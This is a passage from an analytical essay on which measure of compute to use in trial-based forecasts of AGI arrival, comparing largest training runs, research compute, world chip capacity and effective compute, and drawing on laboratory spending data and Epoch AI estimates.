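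Davidson defines C in his equation as the largest run so far, but he would ideally define it as the total computation used to date. The total grows each year by the amount used that year, so a year of research at constant spending still improves the technology. This matters for any forecast that includes a slowdown. With the last section's inputs for a forecast from Grok 4, a prior difficulty (B) of 27.3 and past growth (H) of 20.9, ten years of constant use add 0.88 orders of magnitude to the total and give a probability of 1.8%. If C were the largest run and that stayed flat too, the probability would be zero. Ten more years of tripling would give 9.0%.

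### When final runs take a smaller share

Research compute and the record give different probabilities only when the largest run's share of the year's research compute changes, because a constant ratio between the two cancels out.

If research compute grows from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP a year while the largest run's share falls from 30% to 10%, the largest run grows from 3 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, which counts as 352 trials. The hundredfold growth in research compute counts as 463 trials. The difference of 110 trials, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, comes entirely from the threefold fall in the share and would be the same however much research compute grew.

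That is as many trials as a year of tripling, but it has little effect on a long forecast. With the record growing fivefold a year, the forecast for the ten years after Grok 4 was 12.7%. If the share fell from 30% to 10% before the forecast begins, H is larger and the probability is 12.6%. If it falls by that much during the ten years, window growth (F) is larger and the probability is 13.4%. The share would have to fall more than two-thousandfold within the ten years to raise the forecast by five percentage points.

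The largest training run's share of the field's research compute depends on what fraction of the developer's research compute goes into that run and what fraction of the field's research compute the developer has. New competitors add to the field's total, so they can lower the share even if every laboratory divides its compute as before.

### What final runs cost at three laboratories

The best evidence on how a developer divides its budget is for OpenAI in 2024. The Information and The New York Times reported on documents that the company showed investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users), and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guesses that this meant two years, so that the $1 billion was half of the research compute costs OpenAI incurred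 in 2024. It adds the full $2 billion to the training figure to get $5 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

Epoch AI then estimated that the final runs of the released models cost about $500 million, a tenth of the total. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of this. Epoch's ranges for it are 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of each range gives about $390 million, while the low ends together give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion. The final runs' share is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three in either direction, but even at the high figure, most of the money went elsewhere.

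Denain and Wu extended the comparison to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later. For most of these models, they calculated the cost of the final run from its FLOP, the speed of the chips, the fraction of that speed that training achieves, and the hourly price of the chips.

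| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This share is too low because they could not remove the Hailuo experiments from the total. Denain and Wu also assume in the main text that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's full speed, but use 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make the final runs more expensive and their share larger.

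These are shares of spending, but a compute series is measured in FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them, while developers work hard to keep chips busy during a final run. If experiments got half as many FLOP per dollar as the final run, a final run with 10% of the spending would have 18% of the FLOP.

Data from three companies in roughly the same period can't show whether the final training run's share of research compute is changing, and only a change in that share matters for the choice of series. Among OpenAI's later models, GPT-5 probably lowered the share, since its final run was smaller while the research budget grew, but GPT-6 Astra, the company's largest run, may have raised it again.

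Company accounts published since then give only totals. According to Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, OpenAI's research and development expenses rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and $10.59 billion of the 2025 figure went to Microsoft. If all the money paid to Microsoft was for computing, OpenAI's spending on research compute roughly doubled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, and that research took about half of the computing in 2025. According to the investor documents, research took nearly three quarters in 2024. These figures imply that research compute, measured in chips, roughly tripled. Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, shows that the company spent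 $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. This includes the compute used to serve customers.

Even if final runs' share of research compute never changes, its size matters to a forecaster who sets B from an amount of computation. The evolutionary anchor gives a 50% chance of AGI at 10^41 FLOP, and total research compute is the fairer comparison for it. If final runs are a tenth of each year's research compute and research compute triples every year, the total to date is about fifteen times the latest final runs. That total is 1.2 orders of magnitude closer to 10^41 than the record is, so B falls from 20 to 18.8. The probability of AGI in the ten years after Grok 4 rises from 21.4% to 22.2%.

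### What belongs in the total

Running a model to write synthetic data uses chips in the same way as running it to answer a customer. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of running the model, since the model has to attempt the problems. Research therefore can't be identified by the type of operation, and it is sensible to classify compute by its purpose instead. Denain and Wu count synthetic data as research for this reason.

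The rule fails when one company uses another's product as research material. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own systems. Anthropic's chips produced those exchanges, presumably as part of its ordinary service, so the computation would appear in Anthropic's costs of serving customers and not in MiniMax's research compute.

Computation that runs AI systems as researchers is harder to classify. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 policy paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson, cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If a laboratory replaces a hundred engineers with AI agents and runs the same experiments as before, its research compute rises even though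 it does no more research. It is better to count the agents as labour, so that a series combining labour and compute can include them without counting the switch from people to machines as new effort.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report separately what they spend on people, on compute for experiments and on compute for running AI systems that do research. Until companies do, any figure for research compute will increasingly mix experiments with the running of AI researchers.

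The series should exclude computation that serves products, because answering customers with a finished model isn't an attempt to build a better one. Customers' payments fund research, but the series already includes that research. Research fell from nearly three quarters of OpenAI's computing in 2024 to about half in 2025, so a series that included products would have gained about 39 extra trials at OpenAI that year.

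Rival laboratories often do the same work, so adding up their computation counts that work several times. By Epoch AI's median estimates, five leading developers had a combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including what they use for products, and OpenAI had 28% of that. If the other four only repeated OpenAI's work, the sum would overstate useful effort by a factor of 3.5. Even if there had been no duplication at the start date, this would add at most 126 false trials, or about half an order of magnitude of computation. The true figure must be far smaller, because rivals also try different things.

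Davidson shows why steady waste of this kind is harmless. Economists often assume that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel less than doubles the useful research, and they represent this by raising that number to a power below one. He notes that doing so wouldn't change his results. The same holds for computation, because a fixed power shrinks every order of magnitude, and therefore B, H and F, by the same proportion.

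Academic work matters more for the starting point of the series than for the current total. Universities did much of the early research on AI, so a series that covers only companies would overstate growth. Epoch AI thinks the five leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI computing supply today, but the rest includes cloud rentals and other commercial uses, and nobody has worked out how much of it goes into research.

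### What is known before about 2015

There are no direct figures for research compute in the field's first six decades. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled one of the longest series, which begins in 2014 for DeepMind and 2016 for OpenAI. They estimated even these figures by taking the computation of each company's published models from Epoch's database and assuming that research compute was always a third of it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, had real spending data for OpenAI, but only from 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit that had to file public accounts.

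For 1956 to 2014, then, a forecaster has little choice but to take the growth of the largest run and guess how its share of the field's research compute has changed. Even a very bad guess can have little effect on the forecast. If the largest run took all of that compute in 1956 and takes 1% now, H is 22.9 instead of 20.9, and the ten-year probability falls from 12.7% to 12.2%. If its share instead rose from 1% to 100%, the probability would be 13.1%. The missing decades are therefore a weak reason to prefer the largest run. Uncertainty about future growth is a bigger problem, and it affects both series.

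### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

So far a FLOP has counted the same whether it went into a tiny experiment or one nearly as large as the best current models. Whitfill and Wu tested something relevant to this when they asked whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. The answer depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

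They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, which describes how strongly companies shift from people to compute when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity of 2 means that when the price of compute falls by 1% relative to wages, companies use 2% more compute per employee. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are substitutes, extra researchers can make up for missing compute, for example by designing better experiments. If the elasticity is zero, companies need the two inputs in fixed proportions, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

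The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, with 27 observations, one per company per year. In the first version of the model, researchers work with research compute, in FLOP, and the elasticity is 2.58. In the second version, they work with near-frontier experiments, which means experiments about as large as the biggest models of the time. Whitfill and Wu write the number of these as

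E = x × (research compute) / (training compute),

where x is the gain from being able to learn from smaller experiments. If an experiment with a thousandth of the full computation is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. The elasticity is now −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same companies' spending supports opposite conclusions about whether compute can replace researchers, depending on how compute is priced. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Because the price of a FLOP fell, this looks like they were choosing compute over people. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and by that measure the growing share suggests that companies couldn't do without experiments.

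| Data or method | Elasticity with FLOP | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different estimate of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction for other influences on wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. The estimate of 0.89 is an exception, because a value below 1 would make compute and labour complements in the first version too.

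The second column is also less independent evidence than it looks. Because Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is a fixed third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never changes. They say this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation they fit, which explains much of why it fits so well. The one-third figure comes from OpenAI's reported spending in 2024, but they apply it to the computation of published models, and by Epoch's estimate OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its research as on those final runs. A constant error in the share would not affect the estimate, but a change in the share over the decade would.

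The two versions do show that a forecaster needs a view on how much small experiments reveal about large models before choosing FLOP as the unit. In 2020, 10^24 FLOP was enough for three runs the size of GPT-3, but by 2025 it was only a five-hundredth of the compute for a run the size of Grok 4. If small experiments reveal little about large models, 10^24 FLOP produced far less useful research in 2025 than in 2020, and near-frontier experiments are a better unit of effort.

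When effort is measured in near-frontier experiments, the number a laboratory can run each year depends on the share of its research compute that goes to final runs. If each experiment uses as much compute as the final run (x = 1) and final runs take 10% of research compute, the remaining 90% is enough for nine experiments a year. If final runs take 30%, the rest is enough for 2.3. As long as the share is constant, the laboratory runs the same number every year no matter how fast its compute grows. Counting experiments is then equivalent to counting calendar years, and the rapid scaling since 2010 has no effect on the forecast.

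But a fall in the share matters much more than it did before. When it drops from 30% to 10%, the research-compute measure gains 110 trials once, while near-frontier experiments become nearly four times as frequent and stay that way. If the calendar version of the method, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, fits the pace of research at a 30% share, then after 70 failed years the chance of AGI in the next ten is 2.6%. If the share drops to 10% now, those ten years count as 39 and the chance is 9.5%.

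The number also depends on x, which nobody has measured over time. If x is constant, it cancels out. But if laboratories learn to draw the same conclusions from experiments a tenth of the size, they can run ten times as many with the same chips. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on this: small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones and could plausibly get better at it. Counting near-frontier experiments is a good idea, but there is no data series for it, and there won't be until companies publish the sizes of their experiments. Until then, the measure is mainly useful as a warning that research compute in FLOP may overstate how fast effort is growing.

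### A forecast driven by research compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use research compute to forecast AI capabilities, specifically METR's time horizon. METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Becker works there. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The forecast is based on all the compute that OpenAI used each year for experiments and training, excluding compute for serving customers.

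Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on the computation used in training, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The algorithms improve through experiments, and only compute limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. Once growth has settled, this gives

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute),

where ε measures how much a longer horizon each percentage of extra training compute buys, and r does the same for the effect of experiments on algorithms. If training and experiments always divide the budget in the same way, the horizon grows in proportion to total research compute, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Including researchers in the model reduces the loss only slightly, to about 45%.

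Whitfill and colleagues prefer total research compute to the largest run because the total already includes both training and experiments, whereas someone who starts from training runs has to guess how much compute went to experiments. They also work out the effect of changing how the budget is divided, using an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. In the example where the share of final runs falls from 30% to 10%, the largest run understates effective growth by 0.29 orders of magnitude and research compute overstates it by 0.19, so research compute is somewhat closer. Research compute overstates growth because a larger final run still improves the model directly, and moving money from final runs into experiments gives up some of that benefit.

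To check their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared versions of two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same but the amount of training differs. Over about four orders of magnitude, the time horizon rose along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the top. They don't regard this evidence as decisive. They then made a forecast using OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute grows at its past pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In their forecast, systems can complete month-long tasks half of the time by 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend simply continues. For a success rate of 80%, the delay is seven years. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer.

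The proportionality held for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but time horizons have lengthened faster since 2024 without a comparable acceleration in compute. Better training methods are the most likely explanation, and a model in which algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute grows cannot account for them.

Research compute also limits forecasts based on the largest run. Whitfill and colleagues find that OpenAI's research compute has grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, which doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. The largest run has grown about fivefold a year. A final run can't use more than all of a laboratory's research compute, so if it starts at 10% of the total, it can keep growing faster than the total for only about five and a half years. After that, it can grow only as fast as research compute. Over ten years this caps its growth at 6.2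 orders of magnitude instead of 7.0, and lowers the probability of AGI from 12.7% to 11.3%. A developer that is richer than OpenAI, or more focused on a single run, could keep breaking the record for longer, but the same limit applies to the field as a whole.

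## The computing capacity of the world

World capacity is the computation that all existing machines could perform in a given time. It limits both the largest training run and research compute, because laboratories together cannot use more chips than exist. A forecaster can also treat it as a separate compute series.

The world's computing capacity measures what people could have tried, which is one reason to count it as effort toward AGI. Estimates of it also depend less on what laboratories choose to publish, because chip makers have to report their sales. And a stock of millions of machines grows fairly smoothly, whereas the record for the largest training run stays flat for months and then jumps when one company finishes a run. But most of these machines have never been used for anything related to AGI, so counting them may overstate the effort.

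How serious that objection is depends on which machines a forecaster counts. The forecaster can include every general-purpose computer or only chips made for AI, or can track the price of computation instead.

### Counting every computer

Hilbert and López's *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) is the best-known count. They covered 1986 to 2007 and drew on 1,120 sources for the number of devices in use and the speed of each kind. They measured speed in instructions per second because they could find statistics in that unit. An instruction is one basic step of a processor, which is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference matters little over many orders of magnitude.

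Hilbert and López's main series includes only machines that people direct themselves, from pocket calculators to supercomputers. Their follow-up article, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (2012), added a sample of the processors inside other devices, such as graphics chips and the controllers in household appliances.

| Year | General-purpose computers (instructions per second) | With embedded processors |
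|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10^14 | 7.3 × 10^14 |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^16 |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| 2007 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^20 |

General-purpose capacity grew by 4.3 orders of magnitude in 21 years, or about 61% a year. With the embedded processors included, capacity grew by 5.4 orders of magnitude, or about 81% a year. The choice of which machines to count therefore changes past growth (H) by more than an order of magnitude.

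Hilbert and López classed graphics chips as application-specific because they were designed to draw images on a screen. By 2007 these chips held most of the world's computing capacity, and Nvidia's present AI chips descend from them. Excluding them in 2007 as irrelevant to AI would have left out the hardware that AI researchers were about to adopt.

Idle machines are less of a problem. Hilbert and López used the time people spent at their computers to estimate that users drew on between 5.8% and 9.1% of the installed capacity. Because that share varied by no more than a factor of 1.6, counting only the capacity in use would change the growth by at most 0.2 orders of magnitude.

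### Was anyone trying in 1990?

Capacity grew by roughly 40% a year until the early 1990s. Extrapolating from the 1986 figure at that rate gives about 1.2 × 10^15 instructions per second for all the world's general-purpose computers in 1990. If each instruction counts as a FLOP, those computers could have done about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in a year of running continuously. That is roughly an eighth of the computation used to train GPT-3, so nobody in 1990 could have trained GPT-3 on any budget.

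AI researchers used almost none of this capacity. A straight line through Davidson's series, from one dollar's worth of computation in 1956 to the start of the recent boom, puts the largest training run of 1990 at around 10^13 FLOP. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the world's computers could have done 10^13 FLOP in about a hundredth of a second.

It is odd to count a year of the world's computing capacity as a year of failed effort toward AGI. People who bought calculators and home computers weren't trying to build AGI, so the fact that their machines didn't produce it is no evidence of how hard AGI is. Forecasters have reason to lower their estimates only when people tried and failed, not when they had the computing power to try.

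The objection is right about the level of the series, but the method uses only growth, so a constant share cancels out, even if it is one part in four billion. General-purpose capacity grew by 61% a year between 1986 and 2007, and the record for the largest training run grew by roughly 60% a year on average between 1956 and 2010. As far as these averages show, counting the world's computers before 2010 gives about as many trials a year as counting the largest training run.

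The match is poorer for shorter periods. Capacity grew 15-fold from 1986 to 1993, equivalent to about 270 trials, and 66-fold from 1993 to 2000, equivalent to about 420. Personal computers made up 86% of capacity by 2000. A forecaster using this series would conclude that the search for AGI sped up in the late 1990s because households were buying PCs.

The series has a bigger fault after 2010. If it is extended from the general-purpose computers of 2007 to the 15 million AI chips of early 2026, capacity grew by 3.4 orders of magnitude in eighteen years, while the largest training run grew by about 10 orders of magnitude. This comparison is crude because the two capacity figures count different kinds of machine, but no reasonable alternative closes a gap of that size. The series undercounts recent effort because it misses the shift of computing towards AI, which a forecaster who measures effort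 in computation most wants to capture.

### Counting only AI chips

Counting only AI chips excludes calculators. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative capacity of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips would draw over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

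To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates the number of chips from manufacturers' revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025, which count as 1.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly five times the total it tracks for all of 2022.

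Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It marks its figures for Amazon's older chips as more speculative and warns readers not to take its error ranges for Huawei too literally. It counts chips when companies sell them, although a chip may wait months before it runs in a data centre.

Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1, but it fitted this trend to the amount of compute sold each quarter. The two rates are equal only if growth is steady, and it has not been. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and it raises any average that includes it. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant,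 and Epoch AI suggests that the slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The total responds to such changes with a delay. Suppose the stock triples in a year, from 1 to 3, so that the year's additions are 2. If additions then grow 2.5-fold each year, the next year adds 5 and the stock reaches 8, growing 2.7-fold. The year after, it grows 2.6-fold, and its growth gradually approaches 2.5-fold. This fits the record so far. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 it reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

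Epoch later raised the total for the end of 2025 to about 20 million. The January data couldn't cover the whole year because Nvidia's latest accounts ended in late October. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the stock would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. Google's chips alone added around 2 million in the third quarter of that year, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

Even with a perfect count of the world's chips, their measured capacity would depend on the work they are meant to do. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Its index for agents includes memory and communication between chips, which matter as much as arithmetic for that work. An AGI forecast based on the agent index would therefore count a quarter of an order of magnitude more growth that year than one based on 8-bit operations.

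Forecasting from this series also requires its past growth since 1956 (H). Hilbert and López's data begin in 1986, so growth before then is a guess, but it has little effect on the forecast. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year over the next ten years, window growth (F) is 4.0 orders of magnitude. If the prior difficulty (B) stays at 27.3, the probability of AGI is 9.7% when H is 10 and 8.5% when H is 16.

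### Following the price instead

The price-based trial in Davidson's earlier draft is a 1% fall in the price of computation, so it can be measured without counting machines. But it leaves out growth in spending, which accounts for 6.7 of the 17.7 orders of magnitude by which his record grew between 1956 and 2020.

The other eleven orders of magnitude, spread over 64 years, average 0.17 a year, surprisingly close to the recent rate of improvement in what a dollar buys (49% a year, also 0.17 orders of magnitude). A forecaster who uses a price that falls this steadily is in effect counting years, with a different first-trial probability. The forecast would therefore not change in response to the boom in AI spending.

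Computation also has no single price. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered nearly six times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's newer chips delivered about twice as much as the H100. To account for these differences, Epoch gives more weight to widely sold chips.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Trials per year |
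|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers | 1986–2007 | 61% | 0.21 | 48 |
| With embedded processors | 1986–2007 | 81% | 0.26 | 60 |
| AI chips sold per quarter | since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 0.52 | 120 |
| AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 92 |
| Price of computation | 1956–2020 | 48% | 0.17 | 40 |
| Largest training run | since 2020 | 5-fold | 0.70 | 162 |

### How large a run the world could support

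The largest training run has grown faster than the stock of chips, and that can't go on for ever. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Fifteen million of them would perform 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and a year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so they could do

1.5 × 10^22 × 3.2 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year.

Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 0.1% of that capacity. The share is nearer 0.2% compared with the smaller stock of mid-2025, when Grok 4 came out. Counting 8-bit operations would double the capacity, and using the speed training achieves in practice would cut it by more than half, but the share would be small with either correction.

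A gap of almost three orders of magnitude sounds like plenty of room. But if the record grows fivefold a year and capacity 2.5-fold, the record's share doubles every year. Starting from Grok 4, the largest run would need every AI chip in the world for a whole year by about late 2034. The ten-year forecast of 12.7% in the section on the largest training run assumes fivefold growth until 2035, so it describes a future in which either chip production speeds up a great deal or a single run uses more computation than exists. (If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the collision would come around 2040.)

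In orders of magnitude, the record grows by the growth in capacity plus the growth in the share of capacity that one run takes. Capacity can keep growing, but the share stops at some maximum. The table applies this to the ten years after Grok 4, with B at 27.3, H at 20.9 and capacity growing 2.5-fold a year. The record grows fivefold a year until one run takes the maximum share, and then grows only as fast as capacity.

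| Largest share of a year's capacity that one run can take | When the record reaches it | Window growth F | Probability of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's share, with no further rise | at once | 4.0 | 7.6% |
| 1% | early 2028 | 4.8 | 9.0% |
| 10% | mid-2031 | 5.8 | 10.7% |
| 100% | late 2034 | 6.8 | 12.3% |

No company can reach the last row, because a run that lasts 100 days can use at most 27% of a year's capacity and no company will ever have all the chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's chips, used half of them for research, and put about a tenth of its research spending into final runs, so its maximum share would be between 0.5% and 0.75%. A company with 40% of the chips that also used half of them for research, and put 30% of that research compute into one run, could reach 6%. The plausible limits therefore lie between roughly 0.5% and 10%.

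The size of a single site could limit the record for training compute sooner. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. For the record to grow fivefold a year, developers would have to make up the difference with longer runs or runs spread over several sites.

### Who has the chips

How quickly the share can rise depends on how many chips the leading laboratories already use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The laboratories inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%. This second figure assumes that they use about half of the compute their parent companies own, which the author calls a first-pass guess.

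The five laboratories' share depends partly on how long new chips take to start work. If companies install chips three months after buying them, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Epoch's later median estimates for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of that total. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share is 51%. "Less than half" is therefore a reasonable summary, but without much margin.

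The rest of the chips are used by smaller AI companies, by people running freely available models, and for tasks such as choosing what appears in an Instagram feed. So the objection about 1990 still applies to AI chips, though far less strongly. If the other four leading developers divide their compute as OpenAI did in 2025, the five together use about a fifth of the world's AI chips for research.

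Ownership of AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Renting makes it easier for a laboratory to increase its share quickly, because it can take over existing chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year.

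Epoch illustrates how fast the spare capacity could run out. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, while the world's total grows threefold. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips.

The evidence from 2026 is less clear than this example. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, three times as much as the year before, and in November Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. World capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so both companies' shares would have been rising if prices had stayed constant. But the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May. If the laboratories paid that increase on everything,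 Anthropic's compute grew about 3.1-fold and OpenAI's only 2.3-fold. Their costs probably rose less than that because of long contracts and more efficient new chips, so OpenAI's share may well have risen too, but the spending figures aren't enough to show it.

Once the spare capacity is gone, keeping up fourfold annual growth in compute would require spending to grow 2.7-fold each year, because chips improve by only about 49% a year per dollar. Epoch suggests a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of the world's annual output. At that pace, spending would pass $19 trillion in 2030, more than 15% of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch concludes that this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

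Computing capacity would keep growing during a slowdown. If annual spending levelled off after a year in which the stock of chips had tripled, continued purchases of better chips would still double the stock the next year and raise it 1.7-fold the year after. Laboratories could also keep doing research and training new models with the compute they already had.

### A rise that can happen only once

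Some people conclude that AGI is more likely to arrive while spending on AI and AI's share of chips are rising than in any period of similar length afterwards. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made this argument in July 2025 in the Limitless Podcast episode *Dwarkesh Patel*. He said that the compute used to train the leading systems can't keep growing fourfold a year, because by 2028, or 2030 at the latest, developers will run short of energy, factories for the most advanced chips, and national income to pay for the growth. For him, the big question is whether AGI comes before then.

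Davidson's method supports this argument, but the effect it gives is modest. Suppose one run can take at most 10% of a year's capacity, so that the record's growth slows in 2031. The yearly probability of AGI then falls from 1.3% in the last year of fivefold growth to under 0.8% in the first year of 2.5-fold growth. If spending then stopped growing and only better chips raised the total, the probability would eventually fall to about 0.3%.

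Someone who expects AGI to need not much more computation than is used today would get higher probabilities and a similar drop. In Davidson's model without the long tail, the same slowdown in 2031 lowers the probability from 4.4% in the last year of fast growth to 2.6% in the first year of slow growth.

In both models the drop follows almost directly from the slower growth of the record, and whether there is a drop depends on the choice of series. When a larger share of computing capacity goes to AI, this adds trials to the record and to research compute, but none to world capacity. A company that moves chips from a social network's feed to training a model adds no effort on the capacity series. A forecaster who counts capacity therefore has no reason to expect a peak in the years before 2030, unless chip production itself is growing unusually fast.

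Moving chips from other work to AI research increases effort toward AGI but leaves total capacity unchanged, which is a strong reason not to use capacity as the measure of effort. Capacity is more useful for estimating how long the faster series can keep their pace. Its history also gives some warning about the size of the peak. Additions grew sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold per year after that, so part of the slowdown in the growth of chip production has already happened, while the laboratories have kept growing by taking a larger share.

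A slowdown must come, but its date is much less certain. It could arrive in 2028 if no run can take more than 1% of the world's capacity. It could arrive much later if AI raises economic growth enough to pay for faster chip production, and the years when the share was rising would then not have been exceptional. Patel doesn't expect everything to be settled by 2030. The show notes for Limitless Podcast give his estimate as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, so AGI could arrive well after the rapid scaling has ended.

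## Physical operations or effective compute

The three series so far treat a FLOP in 1990 and a FLOP in 2025 as the same amount of effort. Developers now get far more out of each FLOP, and many forecasters adjust for this by using effective compute, which is FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using algorithms four times as efficient as those of the reference year. The run counts as 4 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, because training an equally good model with the old algorithms would have taken that much.

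If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, which raises the number of trials from 162 to 272 a year. To count the extra 110, a forecaster has to know how fast efficiency is rising and whether a gain in efficiency is effort in the same sense as a bigger run.

### Holding the score fixed

Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they pick a test score and compare the compute used by the first model to reach it with the least compute used by any later model that did. If the compute used fell from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP in two years, efficiency rose tenfold, or 3.2-fold a year.

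In 2013, Katja Grace compared gains from algorithms with gains from hardware over several decades, in areas such as chess, Go, physics simulation and software for solving logic problems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports her conclusion that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. She suggested treating these figures as optimistic, partly because people notice problems where progress is fast.

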